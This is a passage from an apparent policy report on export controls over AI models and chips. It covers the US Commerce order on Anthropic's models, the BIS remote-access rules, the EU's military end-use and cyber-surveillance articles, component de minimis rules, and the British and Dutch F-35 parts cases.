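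On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the second letter, in which Lutnick credited "significant progress" in talks with the company but kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted until Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the shutdown had hurt the people who defend computer systems against attack.

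### Export, release and deemed export

Under the EAR, sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. If Anthropic emailed Fable's parameters to a laboratory in France, it would be exporting them. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A chip designer in California who shows a controlled blueprint to a Chinese colleague may need a licence.

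Whether remote access counts as an export depends largely on the word "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable, arguing that it is "a considerable stretch" to call a user's exchange with the model a release, because the user gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters, architecture or source code. The argument does not extend to foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the parameters, since they probably do receive the technology.

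BIS had also been consistent on cloud services, concluding in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR and issuing further opinions in 2011 and 2014. Under this position, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could host software on a US server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown adds that industry has relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

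These opinions assume that a customer who uses a tool remotely cannot take it away. That assumption holds well for accounting software but less well for a general model, because the model's answer may itself be a tool, such as a working program for breaking into a network.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not have this authority yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

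### Distillation

The government's best reply may be that a model's abilities can be copied from its answers. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what Fable can do, remote access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology.

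The Harvard Law Review finds the closest parallel to remote model access in ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, but the process is slow and difficult. The deemed export rule still covers only source code, not object code. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one either.

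The parallel is legally sound but may understate the practical risk, because a laboratory can automate its questions. Distillation still takes many questions. The risk of it could justify limits on heavy automated use, or a duty to investigate accounts that send suspicious volumes of prompts, but it is a poor reason to cut off a translator who asks Fable ten questions a day.

### When a single answer may be controlled technology

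In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He has also raised a theory that avoids the dispute over release. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology to include information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, while the EAR use the word "required". If Claude explained to a foreign engineer how to make a controlled missile part, the explanation itself might be controlled technology, and the engineer would clearly have received it.

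This theory would probably not cover the two steps of the invented pipeline that most influence the officer's decision. The summary of intercepted messages describes what people said, and the ranked list describes vehicles, so neither explains how to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The theory fits the loading code better because the integrator receives source code, but code that only imports files would rarely need a licence.

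Lutnick's order was not based on this theory. As the Harvard Law Review points out, the order restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled items that their answers would help someone make. Answers Claude has not yet written also provide only potential access, which BIS does not count as a release. A narrower order could have listed the forbidden subjects, but Anthropic would then have had to judge the content of each answer and the nationality of its reader.

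Other legal routes also had problems. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a control-list entry for the parameters of some advanced models, but in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Treasury can restrict certain cloud services under its sanctions on Russia, but the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with specified technical abilities into a temporary category on the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, whereas Anthropic learned of the requirement from a private letter after release.

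### The lawsuit and the hearing

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to annul and block the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable and its answers are protected informational materials. Since Commerce withdrew the order a week later, the court may never have to decide whether access is an export, and BIS could then claim again in its next letter that it is.

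S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it came from the government's own assessment of the risks and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, as the body that does such work.

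Jayapal worried about improvised enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on releasing advanced models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When he was asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate with voluntary testing before release, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

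That answer makes the legal uncertainty matter less to the government. A vendor that doubts BIS's authority can sue, but it may lose weeks of sales before a judge rules. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, and a customer brought the lawsuit.

### Asking what a rented chip is for

BIS has a firmer legal basis for controlling chips, because someone has to ship them. But a Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them at a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and train or run a model without importing a chip. The cloud opinions allowed the data centre to rent out that time.

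BIS first addressed this gap in a policy statement of 13 May 2025, which warned exporters that they might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company. The warning applied if they knew that the company would train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction for customers based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covered Americans who knowingly supported such training. Accompanying guidance recommended checks on new customers, including where their parent companies were headquartered.

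The policy statement came closer than any later rule to addressing what a model was for. It was also hard to apply, because a data centre operator that rents out processors may see how busy they are without knowing whether the finished model will sort parcels or intercepted phone calls.

### Customer checks in the January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its controls on some chips and asked for more information about their users in return. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, lets exporters apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. BIS now reviews these applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

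The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use, and that no military or military-intelligence end user will get remote access to them. It must also describe how the Chinese buyer screens its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or that have a parent company there.

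Some of the conditions apply to models that customers train on the chips. Without BIS's agreement, neither a buyer that rents out the chips nor the customers who rent them may pass a model's parameters to anyone the licence application did not disclose. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing an open-weight model. They also may not give a barred user remote access, "directly or indirectly", to any algorithm trained on the chips. Suppose a Chinese company trains a text model on rented H200s and an integrator builds it into the army's targeting software. The company would breach the condition by serving the integrator's requests, even though the army never handled the chips and received only a ranked list.

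The rule covers a component further from its supplier than any usage policy or contract discussed so far. But the American chip seller depends on the Chinese buyer for most of its information, and the buyer depends on its own customers. BIS promises to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but this may be difficult inside a Chinese data centre. The rule also requires testing by an independent laboratory, but the laboratory tests only the chips' performance, before they leave the United States.

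### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also restricted the renting of chips outside China. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new official term for AI, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

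"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network. The usual de minimis exemption does not apply, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

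BIS regulates the shipment of a chip and later changes in its use, but it did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will therefore need a licence even if it bought its chips for someone else. Because the rule is tied to a shipment, it has a sounder legal basis than the order to Anthropic, which could apply without the transfer of any chip or file. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud services without ending it.

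According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence", including on a customer's direct and indirect owners. An operator therefore has to trace a customer registered in Singapore to its ultimate parent and measure how much computing power the whole arrangement supplies. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future chip supplies.

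The licence requirement depends on who owns the customer and how many chips it rents, so the operator does not have to find out whether the customer is building a weapon. BIS justifies the rule partly by the danger that rented chips could help develop advanced conventional weapons, but the rule covers a Chinese film studio that rents 1,000 H200s for AI animation as well as an arms maker that rents the same number. Purpose matters mainly for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people and are exempt. This test is easier to apply than the one in the 2025 policy statement because operators can check most of it against company registers and billing records, without reading a customer's data.

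The threshold is also poor at catching small components. Training a leading general model takes far more than 760 chips, but a small open-weight model, such as the version of Llama in the Qianyue code, can summarise posts on a single machine. A police contractor in China could rent enough chips abroad for that work and stay well below the threshold. The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control-list entry for model parameters. BIS therefore now has detailed rules for large-scale chip rental but no equivalent published rule for access to the models that run on those chips.

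## The EU rules on military end use and cyber-surveillance

The European Union also controls some exports according to their purpose, and since 2021 it has had a separate rule for surveillance technology. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies in all 27 member states, whose own authorities decide on licences, which EU law calls "authorisations". Dual-use items on a common control list, Annex I, need an authorisation to leave the EU. Articles 4 and 5 extend this requirement to some unlisted items, depending on how the buyer intends to use them.

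Software counts as an item, and a company exports it by sending a copy abroad or making it available electronically to someone outside the EU. An integrator in Lyon that lets a ministry outside the EU download its product is therefore exporting. As under US law, it is less clear whether letting the ministry send prompts to a model on a French server is an export. Article 8 separately covers technical services, but only those related to both listed items and the weapons purposes in Article 4, unless a member state extends the coverage.

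### Military end use under Article 4

Under Article 4, an exporter needs an authorisation for an unlisted item if the authorities tell it that the item is or may be intended, even in part, for certain weapons purposes. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the rule covers any use "in connection with" developing, producing, handling, operating or maintaining them, whatever the destination. Article 4 also covers parts for military goods that were illegally exported from a member state.

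For conventional weapons, the rule usually applies only if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo. The embargo must come from a decision or common position of the EU Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, so it is debatable whether it counts. The item must also have a "military end-use", which can take three forms:

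- incorporation into an item on a member state's military list;
- use of production, test or analytical equipment, such as machine tools, or components for it, to develop, produce or maintain such an item;
- use of unfinished products, such as rough castings, in a plant that produces such items.

The EU test is narrower than the US test, which covers anything that "supports or contributes to" a military item's development, production, operation or repair. A laptop that diagnoses faults in a tank meets both tests, since it is test equipment used for maintenance. An ordinary tablet on which the crew reads the tank's operating manual arguably contributes to operating the tank, but it fits none of the EU's forms of military end use. Software for designing a drone's wing clearly contributes to development under the US test, but an exporter in the EU could argue that software is not "equipment".

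The omission of "operation" looks deliberate, because the same article includes it for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It helps exporters, who can more easily check whether their product is a part, a machine or a casting than judge whether it "contributes" to something. A lamp for a missile factory meets the US test on a literal reading but falls outside the European one.

However, much of a general model's contribution comes from its operation. Suppose the army in the invented pipeline belongs to a country under embargo, and a European integrator works for it. If the integrator's loading code becomes part of targeting software on the military list, that is incorporation. But if the integrator keeps the model on its own server and sends the army only summaries and a ranked list of vehicles, it supplies no part, equipment or unfinished product. The ranking would probably need no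 authorisation under Article 4, even though it shapes the choice of target.

### What makes something a cyber-surveillance item

Article 5 can apply to any destination outside the EU, whether or not it is under an embargo. It covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that are or may be intended for use in connection with internal repression or serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law. The EU defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use products "specially designed" for the "covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer or communication systems.

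The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5*, published by the European Commission on 16 October 2024, explain each part of this definition. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls* notes that they are not legally binding on exporters. "Specially designed" means that the product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Surveillance is covert if people cannot objectively expect it. "Natural persons" excludes objects and sites, so software that only ranks vehicles is outside the definition. A product needs only one of the four technical abilities, and one that analyses data does not have to collect any.

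Facial recognition is a borderline case. The guidelines recognise that it has many other uses, such as confirming someone's identity, but software that analyses stored video could qualify if its developer designed it specially for covert surveillance. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, objected in October 2024 that many of the most worrying systems use footage from visible cameras, which makes the surveillance hard to call covert. The guidelines already address part of this objection, because they say surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone uses the data for a purpose that people do not know about. For example, a ministry might run traffic footage through a face-matching system to identify demonstrators. It would still be unclear whether the developer had designed the software specially for covert surveillance.

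The guidance on location tracking notes that police use the technology to follow suspects, while companies use it to count shoppers, track staff or target advertising, but it does not specify which products need a licence. The definition excludes ordinary video cameras but may cover a complete system that combines cameras with AI.

### Exporters who are told, aware or suspicious

An exporter's duty under Article 5 depends on what it knows.

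| What the exporter knows | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The authorities have told it that the item is or may be intended for repression or serious violations | Get an authorisation |
| Its own checks have made it aware of such an intention | Notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs an authorisation |
| It has grounds for suspicion | Nothing under the regulation itself, but get an authorisation if national law requires one |

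Article 4 works the same way. In both cases, awareness requires positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and a theoretical risk is not enough. That is a higher bar than the US standard, which includes awareness of a high probability. But under the guidelines, an exporter should still take steps to learn enough to judge the risk, and Germany's export authority warns in a leaflet that "passivity does not protect".

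The duty to act on suspicion varies from country to country. According to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (8 May 2026), nine states require an authorisation when an exporter has grounds to suspect that a surveillance item may be misused, and Belgium does so in two of its regions. The other 17, including Germany, France, Spain, Greece, Poland and the Netherlands, do not. If both only suspect misuse, a company in Milan may therefore need an authorisation for a sale that a competitor in Munich could make without one. Fifteen states require an authorisation on suspicion of the weapons purposes in Article 4, and Belgium again does so in part.

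The guidelines recommend four steps before a sale. The exporter should check whether its product meets the definition, then whether buyers could misuse it, including as a component of a larger system. It should look into the end user and any resellers, the human rights situation in the country and the risk of diversion. Finally, it should use its findings to prevent harm, which may mean dropping the sale.

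A product raises a red flag if sellers market it for covert surveillance, if someone has misused a similar product, or if it could help "set up, customise or configure" a system known for abuse. The last flag fits the engineer's loading code in the interior ministry's pipeline well. Other flags concern the buyer, such as close ties to a government with a record of repression.

Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), a report on European surveillance exports, criticises this arrangement for relying on exporters to report risks when they have a commercial interest in staying silent. A seller that investigates thoroughly is more likely to become "aware", and so to endanger its sale. A legal duty to act on suspicion would reduce this incentive to remain ignorant but not remove it.

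### A general model that sorts intercepted messages

Suppose a ministry abroad uses a European vendor's general model to sort intercepted messages by topic and pick out the names of protest organisers. The model analyses data from a telecommunication system without the senders' knowledge, and the ministry plans to arrest the people identified. The model is still probably not a cyber-surveillance item, because covert surveillance was not the main purpose of its development. The vendor trained it to handle text of every kind, and sorting intercepted messages uses the same ability as sorting customer complaints.

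This would hold even if the ministry explained its plan to the vendor in writing, because the duty to notify applies only to products that meet the definition. Both the US military end-use rule and Anthropic's usage policy give more weight to what the customer is doing. A lawyer for the authorities could cite another sentence in the guidelines, which says an item is designed for covert surveillance if its technical features are suitable for it and "objectively enable" it. A general model might pass if that were the only test, but the next sentence requires surveillance to have been the main purpose.

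A Swedish case suggests that authorities may apply the definition narrowly. The company MSAB sells tools that get past a phone's passcode and extract its messages, photos and location history. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the controls because the guidelines treat forensic tools as cyber-surveillance items only if they are specially designed for covert surveillance. Trade data show MSAB exporting to India every year from 2023, though Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone there had used the tools against dissidents. If these tools can fall outside the definition, a general-purpose model very likely does too.

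The position changes if an integrator adapts the model, for example by training it further on intercepted messages until it is good at spotting dissidents. The main purpose of the new version would then be surveillance. The integrator's finished system could also qualify, because the guidelines accept that an "entire system" working with AI may be a cyber-surveillance item even if some of its parts are not. The duty would then fall on the integrator that exports the system. A vendor that supplied the model to an integrator inside the EU would not have exported anything.

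The finished system might already be on the control list in Annex I, which includes communication monitoring software. Police use this software to search lawfully intercepted messages for particular people and to map their contacts. Exporters need an authorisation for it regardless of what they know about the buyer. A system that works from camera logs and purchased location data might fall outside that entry, in which case only Article 5 could cover it.

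A component can itself be a cyber-surveillance item. SIPRI cites deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic and has ordinary uses in network security. A supplier might sell it as a civilian product that someone later builds into a surveillance system. By SIPRI's reading, Article 5 could apply if the component itself meets the "specially designed" test. SIPRI also thinks the article might cover systems for retaining surveillance data, which Germany and Spain already control nationally. General cloud storage, such as the Azure space that held Unit 8200's recordings, would probably fail the test for the same reason as a general model.

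### The principal-element test

The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (14 November 2025) includes a general note to prevent exporters from avoiding controls by hiding a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product. Such a product can need an authorisation if the component is its "principal element" and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for other purposes. Officials weigh the component's quantity, value and technological know-how, along with any other special circumstances.

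Suppose a thermal camera is on the list. The camera is unlikely to be the principal element of a fire engine that carries one. But if a trader screws the camera to a cheap tripod and declares the combination as photographic equipment, the camera provides nearly all the value and the buyer can detach it in a minute.

Unlike the US de minimis rule, the note sets no percentage, so the outcome is harder to predict, but officials can consider know-how as well as price. That would suit a general model, because a downloaded open-weight model may cost an integrator nothing and still provide most of its product's functions. If a control list covered that model, and if officials applied a note about goods to software, they could reasonably call the model the principal element. The buyer could also remove it by copying the file out of the product. A model that the product reaches over the internet is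 harder to remove, because the buyer never has the file.

The note extends controls from a controlled part to the uncontrolled product that contains it, but not from a controlled system to an uncontrolled part that goes into it, such as the engineer's loading code.

### Licences granted and the 2026 evaluation

SIPRI described the use of Article 5 as "limited to date" in October 2024 and thought one likely reason was that exporters did not understand how to apply it. Later figures are consistent with this but do not directly measure how often Article 5 is used. Companies made 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, according to the European Commission's report *on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* of 25 June 2026. Authorities issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials that year, down from 330 and 20 in 2023.

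The total includes both listed and unlisted items, and the Commission's account gives no separate number for Article 5. However, 297 of the applications concerned interception systems, monitoring software or intrusion software, all of which are listed. If the Commission counted each application only once, at most 23 involved unlisted products. Sales that an exporter abandoned after its own checks would not appear in the total.

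Human Rights Watch sought more detail through freedom of information requests to all 27 member states. Seven supplied data, several reported no such exports, and 12 requests failed. According to the data, Bulgaria authorised intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022, and Poland authorised interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The governments of Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have a record of spying on critics. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), a follow-up from June, cautions that licences do not show whether a company shipped anything. Poland's ministry replied that it had examined the risk to human rights and found none.

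These products were on the control list, so the governments had to review the sales and chose to allow them. A wider definition in Article 5 would not have changed the outcome. Human Rights Watch blames a weak requirement, since authorities need only take a country's human rights record into account.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the Commission publishes product types and destinations separately, so readers cannot tell which products went to which countries. The Commission answers that so few companies export this technology that fuller figures could identify them. This concern is fair in principle, but the group could not identify the company behind the Azerbaijan licence even with Bulgaria's more detailed data. Responding to the May report, a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "significantly strengthened" its controls, which member states enforce, according to The Star's *Europe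 exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026).

Businesses that commented on a draft of the guidelines in 2023 asked for case studies and "concrete practical examples" of products that might need a licence, but the final version has none. SIPRI suggests that officials, parliamentarians and campaigners write some together, using invented cases if necessary.

The Commission could address these complaints in its evaluation of the regulation. It told Human Rights Watch that the evaluation might begin as early as May 2026, although the regulation's timetable pointed to September. Its June report mentioned progress towards an evaluation but gave no findings. Human Rights Watch wants exporters of surveillance technology to carry out thorough risk assessments and publish them. Even with that change and better examples, Article 5 would not cover an unmodified general model unless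 the EU also changed the "specially designed" test.

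## Parts inside weapons, from F-35 components to ordinary chips

When a manufacturer abroad builds an imported part into something larger, the part's home government has to decide whether its export controls still apply. In the United States, this usually depends on the part's share of the finished product's value if the part is ordinary or dual-use, but controls on arms parts continue to apply regardless of their share.

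### Counting the American share

BIS's *Part 734*, in the version of 7 April 2026, sets out the calculation for the de minimis rule. A foreign manufacturer works out the value of the controlled US content in its product as a percentage of the product's value. If a Spanish company sells a radio receiver for $1,000,000 and it contains $200,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20 percent. The limit for most destinations is 25 percent, so the company can sell the receiver to Brazil without US permission. A sale to Iran, North Korea or one of the few other countries with a 10 percent limit would come under US control.

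The company counts only parts that would need a US licence if shipped to the same destination on their own. If $120,000 worth could go to Brazil without a licence, only $80,000 counts, and the share falls to 8 percent. The same chip can therefore count for one customer and not for another. The law firm ArentFox Schiff gives the example of a basic US chip that counts as controlled content if the Chinese product containing it is going to Russia.

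BIS leaves its end-use rules out of this count, so a part that would need a licence only because the buyer is an army adds nothing to the total. If the total stays under the limit, the finished product is outside the regulations, and the military end-use rule does not apply to it unless another provision brings it back in. A foreign integrator can thus sell an army a product containing American parts that the American supplier could not have sold to that army directly.

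The result also depends on price. If the Spanish receiver sold for $2,000,000 with the same parts, the share would be exactly 10 percent, and US controls would not apply even to exports to Iran. BIS requires fair market values, which limits how far related companies can manipulate prices, but an expensive product can still contain more American technology than a cheap one before US law applies.

For some combinations, BIS allows no exempt share, so a small part triggers the same controls as a large one. These combinations include certain military components in products bound for countries under a US arms embargo, foreign encryption technology that contains controlled US encryption technology, and some equipment for making advanced chips.

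The rule fits software badly. BIS considers a US item "incorporated" only if the item is essential to the foreign product, normally sold with it and re-exported with it. Source code used to design or produce the product does not count. In the invented pipeline, the loading code could meet this test if the integrator ships it inside the finished system. A general model the system reaches over the internet could not, because nobody re-exports it. A downloaded copy of Llama ships with the product, but it adds nothing to the sum, even if it performs most of the product's functions, because published software is outside US export control.

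### Parts incorporated twice

In an advisory opinion of 14 September 2009, BIS explained how to treat US parts in a foreign product that is then built into a second foreign product. According to Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule*, the US parts are no longer counted at the second step, provided the first product was a "discrete product". BIS still lists the opinion on its website.

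In BIS's example, a foreign company builds American chips into a flight data recorder and sells it to an unrelated aircraft maker, which need not count the chips. An arm's-length sale suggests that a product is discrete, as does the seller regularly offering it on its own or as a replacement part. But if the aircraft maker helped design the recorder or chose its parts, BIS treats the two stages as one manufacturing process, and the chips still count.

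The principle exists because foreign buyers typically have little or no way to find out how much American content is in a finished product they have bought. BIS therefore excuses ignorance that results from an ordinary supply chain, but not from a supply chain the buyer arranged. A similar distinction would be useful for general models. An integrator that buys a standard translation program may not know which model runs inside it, but one that commissions a program to translate intercepted messages can specify the model and ask about its terms.

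### Arms parts that stay under control

The State Department's arms regulations have no general de minimis exemption. Under its guidance of 5 October 2020, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020), controls do not "disappear simply because the defense article is integrated into another item". Exporters call this the see-through rule because officials look through the product to the controlled part.

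In 2006, Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle a case over dozens of airliners it had exported without State Department licences. The aircraft needed licences because they carried the QRS-11, a small motion sensor that manufacturers also used in missile guidance. The sensor cost less than $2,000, so a value test would have treated it as a negligible share of each aircraft's price.

The strict rule has drawbacks for the country that applies it. Some European manufacturers design American arms parts out of their products and advertise the results as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The United States then loses the sale and its control over where the product goes. Such a strict rule is easier to justify for parts that are hard to replace.

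### The factors Britain announced in 2002

Britain considered more openly how significant a part was and how easily it could be replaced. On 8 July 2002 Foreign Secretary Jack Straw announced how the government would assess parts that another country would build into weapons and might then sell on. The immediate case was British head-up displays, which project flight data in front of the pilot, for American F-16 fighters. Some of those aircraft were going to Israel.

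Officials would still judge each application against the ordinary licensing criteria, but would also consider:

- the export policies of the country doing the assembly, and how well it enforced them;
- the importance of Britain's defence relationship with that country;
- how significant the British parts were to the finished product, and to any worrying use of it;
- how easily someone could remove the British parts;
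- the standing of the company or agency receiving them.

The test of significance would suit the hypothetical pipeline better than a percentage, because under that test the ranked list of vehicles would count for more than the format conversion, even though the list is cheap.

The importance of the defence relationship, which is unrelated to the component itself, allows the government to approve a component because refusal would upset an ally, even if the component is essential to the weapon and the final user is a concern. The same consideration decided the F-35 case two decades later.

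### British parts in a shared pool

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that eight partner countries build together. Britain is the second-largest supplier after the United States and the only source of many critical parts. Males and Steyn (2025), in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, mention the ejection seats and the tail sections of the fuselage. British parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to the Global Spares Pool, which keeps existing aircraft flying. Israel is not a partner, but it buys the aircraft and draws on the pool.

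On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. It had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. The foreign secretary called this "the only conclusion available to him". But the government exempted F-35 parts unless it could identify them as going to Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption in court.

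Officials told ministers that the government could stop direct shipments to Israel, but generally could not determine who would receive a part once it entered the pool. This was true of individual spares. Males and Steyn note that a spare Israel draws from the pool may or may not be British. But every new aircraft Israel receives will contain British parts, so the government knew that some tail sections would end up in Israel, even though it could not say which ones.

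The government's argument rested only partly on traceability. The defence secretary also advised that the partners' agreement made it impossible to withhold parts from Israel alone without affecting the whole programme, and that stopping all British supplies, even briefly, would ground or delay allies' aircraft and weaken NATO. The detailed reasons are in secret evidence. The judges accepted that it was unrealistic to expect the other partners to cut Israel off at Britain's request.

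On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring the claim. The judges described the government's decision as a choice to stay in the F-35 programme even though some British parts would ultimately reach Israel. They considered that choice a matter for ministers answerable to Parliament, and declined to rule on Britain's treaty obligations.

Al-Haq lost its challenge even though ministers did not dispute that there was a clear risk of serious violations. Under its own licensing criteria, the government will not grant a licence where such a risk exists. Ministers departed from the criteria, as the 2021 guidance allowed, through a measure announced to Parliament. On 12 November 2025 three more judges refused permission to appeal. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2025), two of Al-Haq's grounds failed because the government had never claimed to apply the criteria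 to F-35 parts.

The F-35 case shows how a shared pool of parts can exempt a supplier from its own rules. Each partner contributes parts without choosing who receives them, and no partner can withdraw without harming the rest. An AI vendor has a milder form of this problem if it can suspend an integrator but not an individual customer of that integrator.

### A Dutch warehouse with a known destination

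The Netherlands hosts one of the F-35 programme's regional warehouses. The warehouse stores US-supplied parts and sends them to countries that fly the jet, including Israel, as Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) explains. The Dutch authorities knew when shipments were going to Israel, and had allowed them since 2016 under a general licence with no end date.

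After the war in Gaza began, the minister reviewed this licence and left it in place. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued. In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations, and ordered the state to stop the shipments. WorldECR (2025) reports that government lawyers had argued a ban would be pointless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway.

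That argument was probably right about the effect on Israel's air force, since the parts originally came from the United States. But if courts accepted it, no supplier of a replaceable part would have to refuse, because each could point to another. A clear-risk test, which concerns what an exporter may contribute to, would then lose most of its force.

On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) partly agreed with the government. It held that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, because that was the minister's task. But it held that a minister who reassesses a licence must apply the binding criteria in the Arms Trade Treaty and EU rules. If there is a clear risk of serious violations, the minister may no longer allow the exports. The court gave him six weeks to decide again and left the export ban in force in the meantime.

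The Dutch minister therefore had less freedom than the British one. Once he found a clear risk, the value of the alliance could not outweigh it. However, the court also held that new events do not oblige a minister to reopen an existing licence. The minister had lost partly because he chose to reassess the licence, so a more cautious minister might leave an old one alone. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the court more generally for focusing much more on the wording of the international rules than on their purpose.

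The new assessment came in a letter of 14 November 2025, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025). Israel and Hamas had agreed to a ceasefire on 10 October, but ministers thought one month was too short to judge whether it would last. They continued to exclude Israel from the general licence and promised another assessment within six months. They carried it out in mid-May 2026, according to a later letter on 1848.nl, a site that republishes parliamentary papers.

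The November letter also made clear that exports to other countries would continue, so PAX's *Crucial victory* claims only that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone "directly" to Israel since 12 February 2024. Dutch companies also make parts for new aircraft, and parts sent to the American assembly line can still reach Israel inside a finished jet. In July 2024 a court in The Hague declined to extend the ban to those parts. Dutch law thus stopped shipments known to be going to Israel but, much like the British exemption, still allowed the export of parts that could arrive there in finished jets.

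Even the tracking of purpose-built parts has gaps. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that contractors had lost more than a million F-35 spares since 2018, worth over $85 million, and that the Pentagon's F-35 office had reviewed fewer than 2 percent of the losses. In November 2026 Dutch ministers had to respond to a news report that China had obtained sensitive F-35 parts. Their reply, in 1848.nl's *Schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht ‘Problemen voor de F-35’* (2026), starts by explaining the shared pool. Still, the F-35 programme has a list of its customers, and governments can find out which of them fly the aircraft, while makers of ordinary chips have no such list of the devices their products end up in.

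### What investigators found inside Russian weapons

In August 2022 RUSI, a British defence think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 Russian weapons and military systems that Ukrainian forces had captured or recovered. RUSI found at least 450 different foreign components in them, most from American companies. At least 80 were of types already subject to US export controls. The rest were mostly chips of a kind also used in cars, appliances and factory machines.

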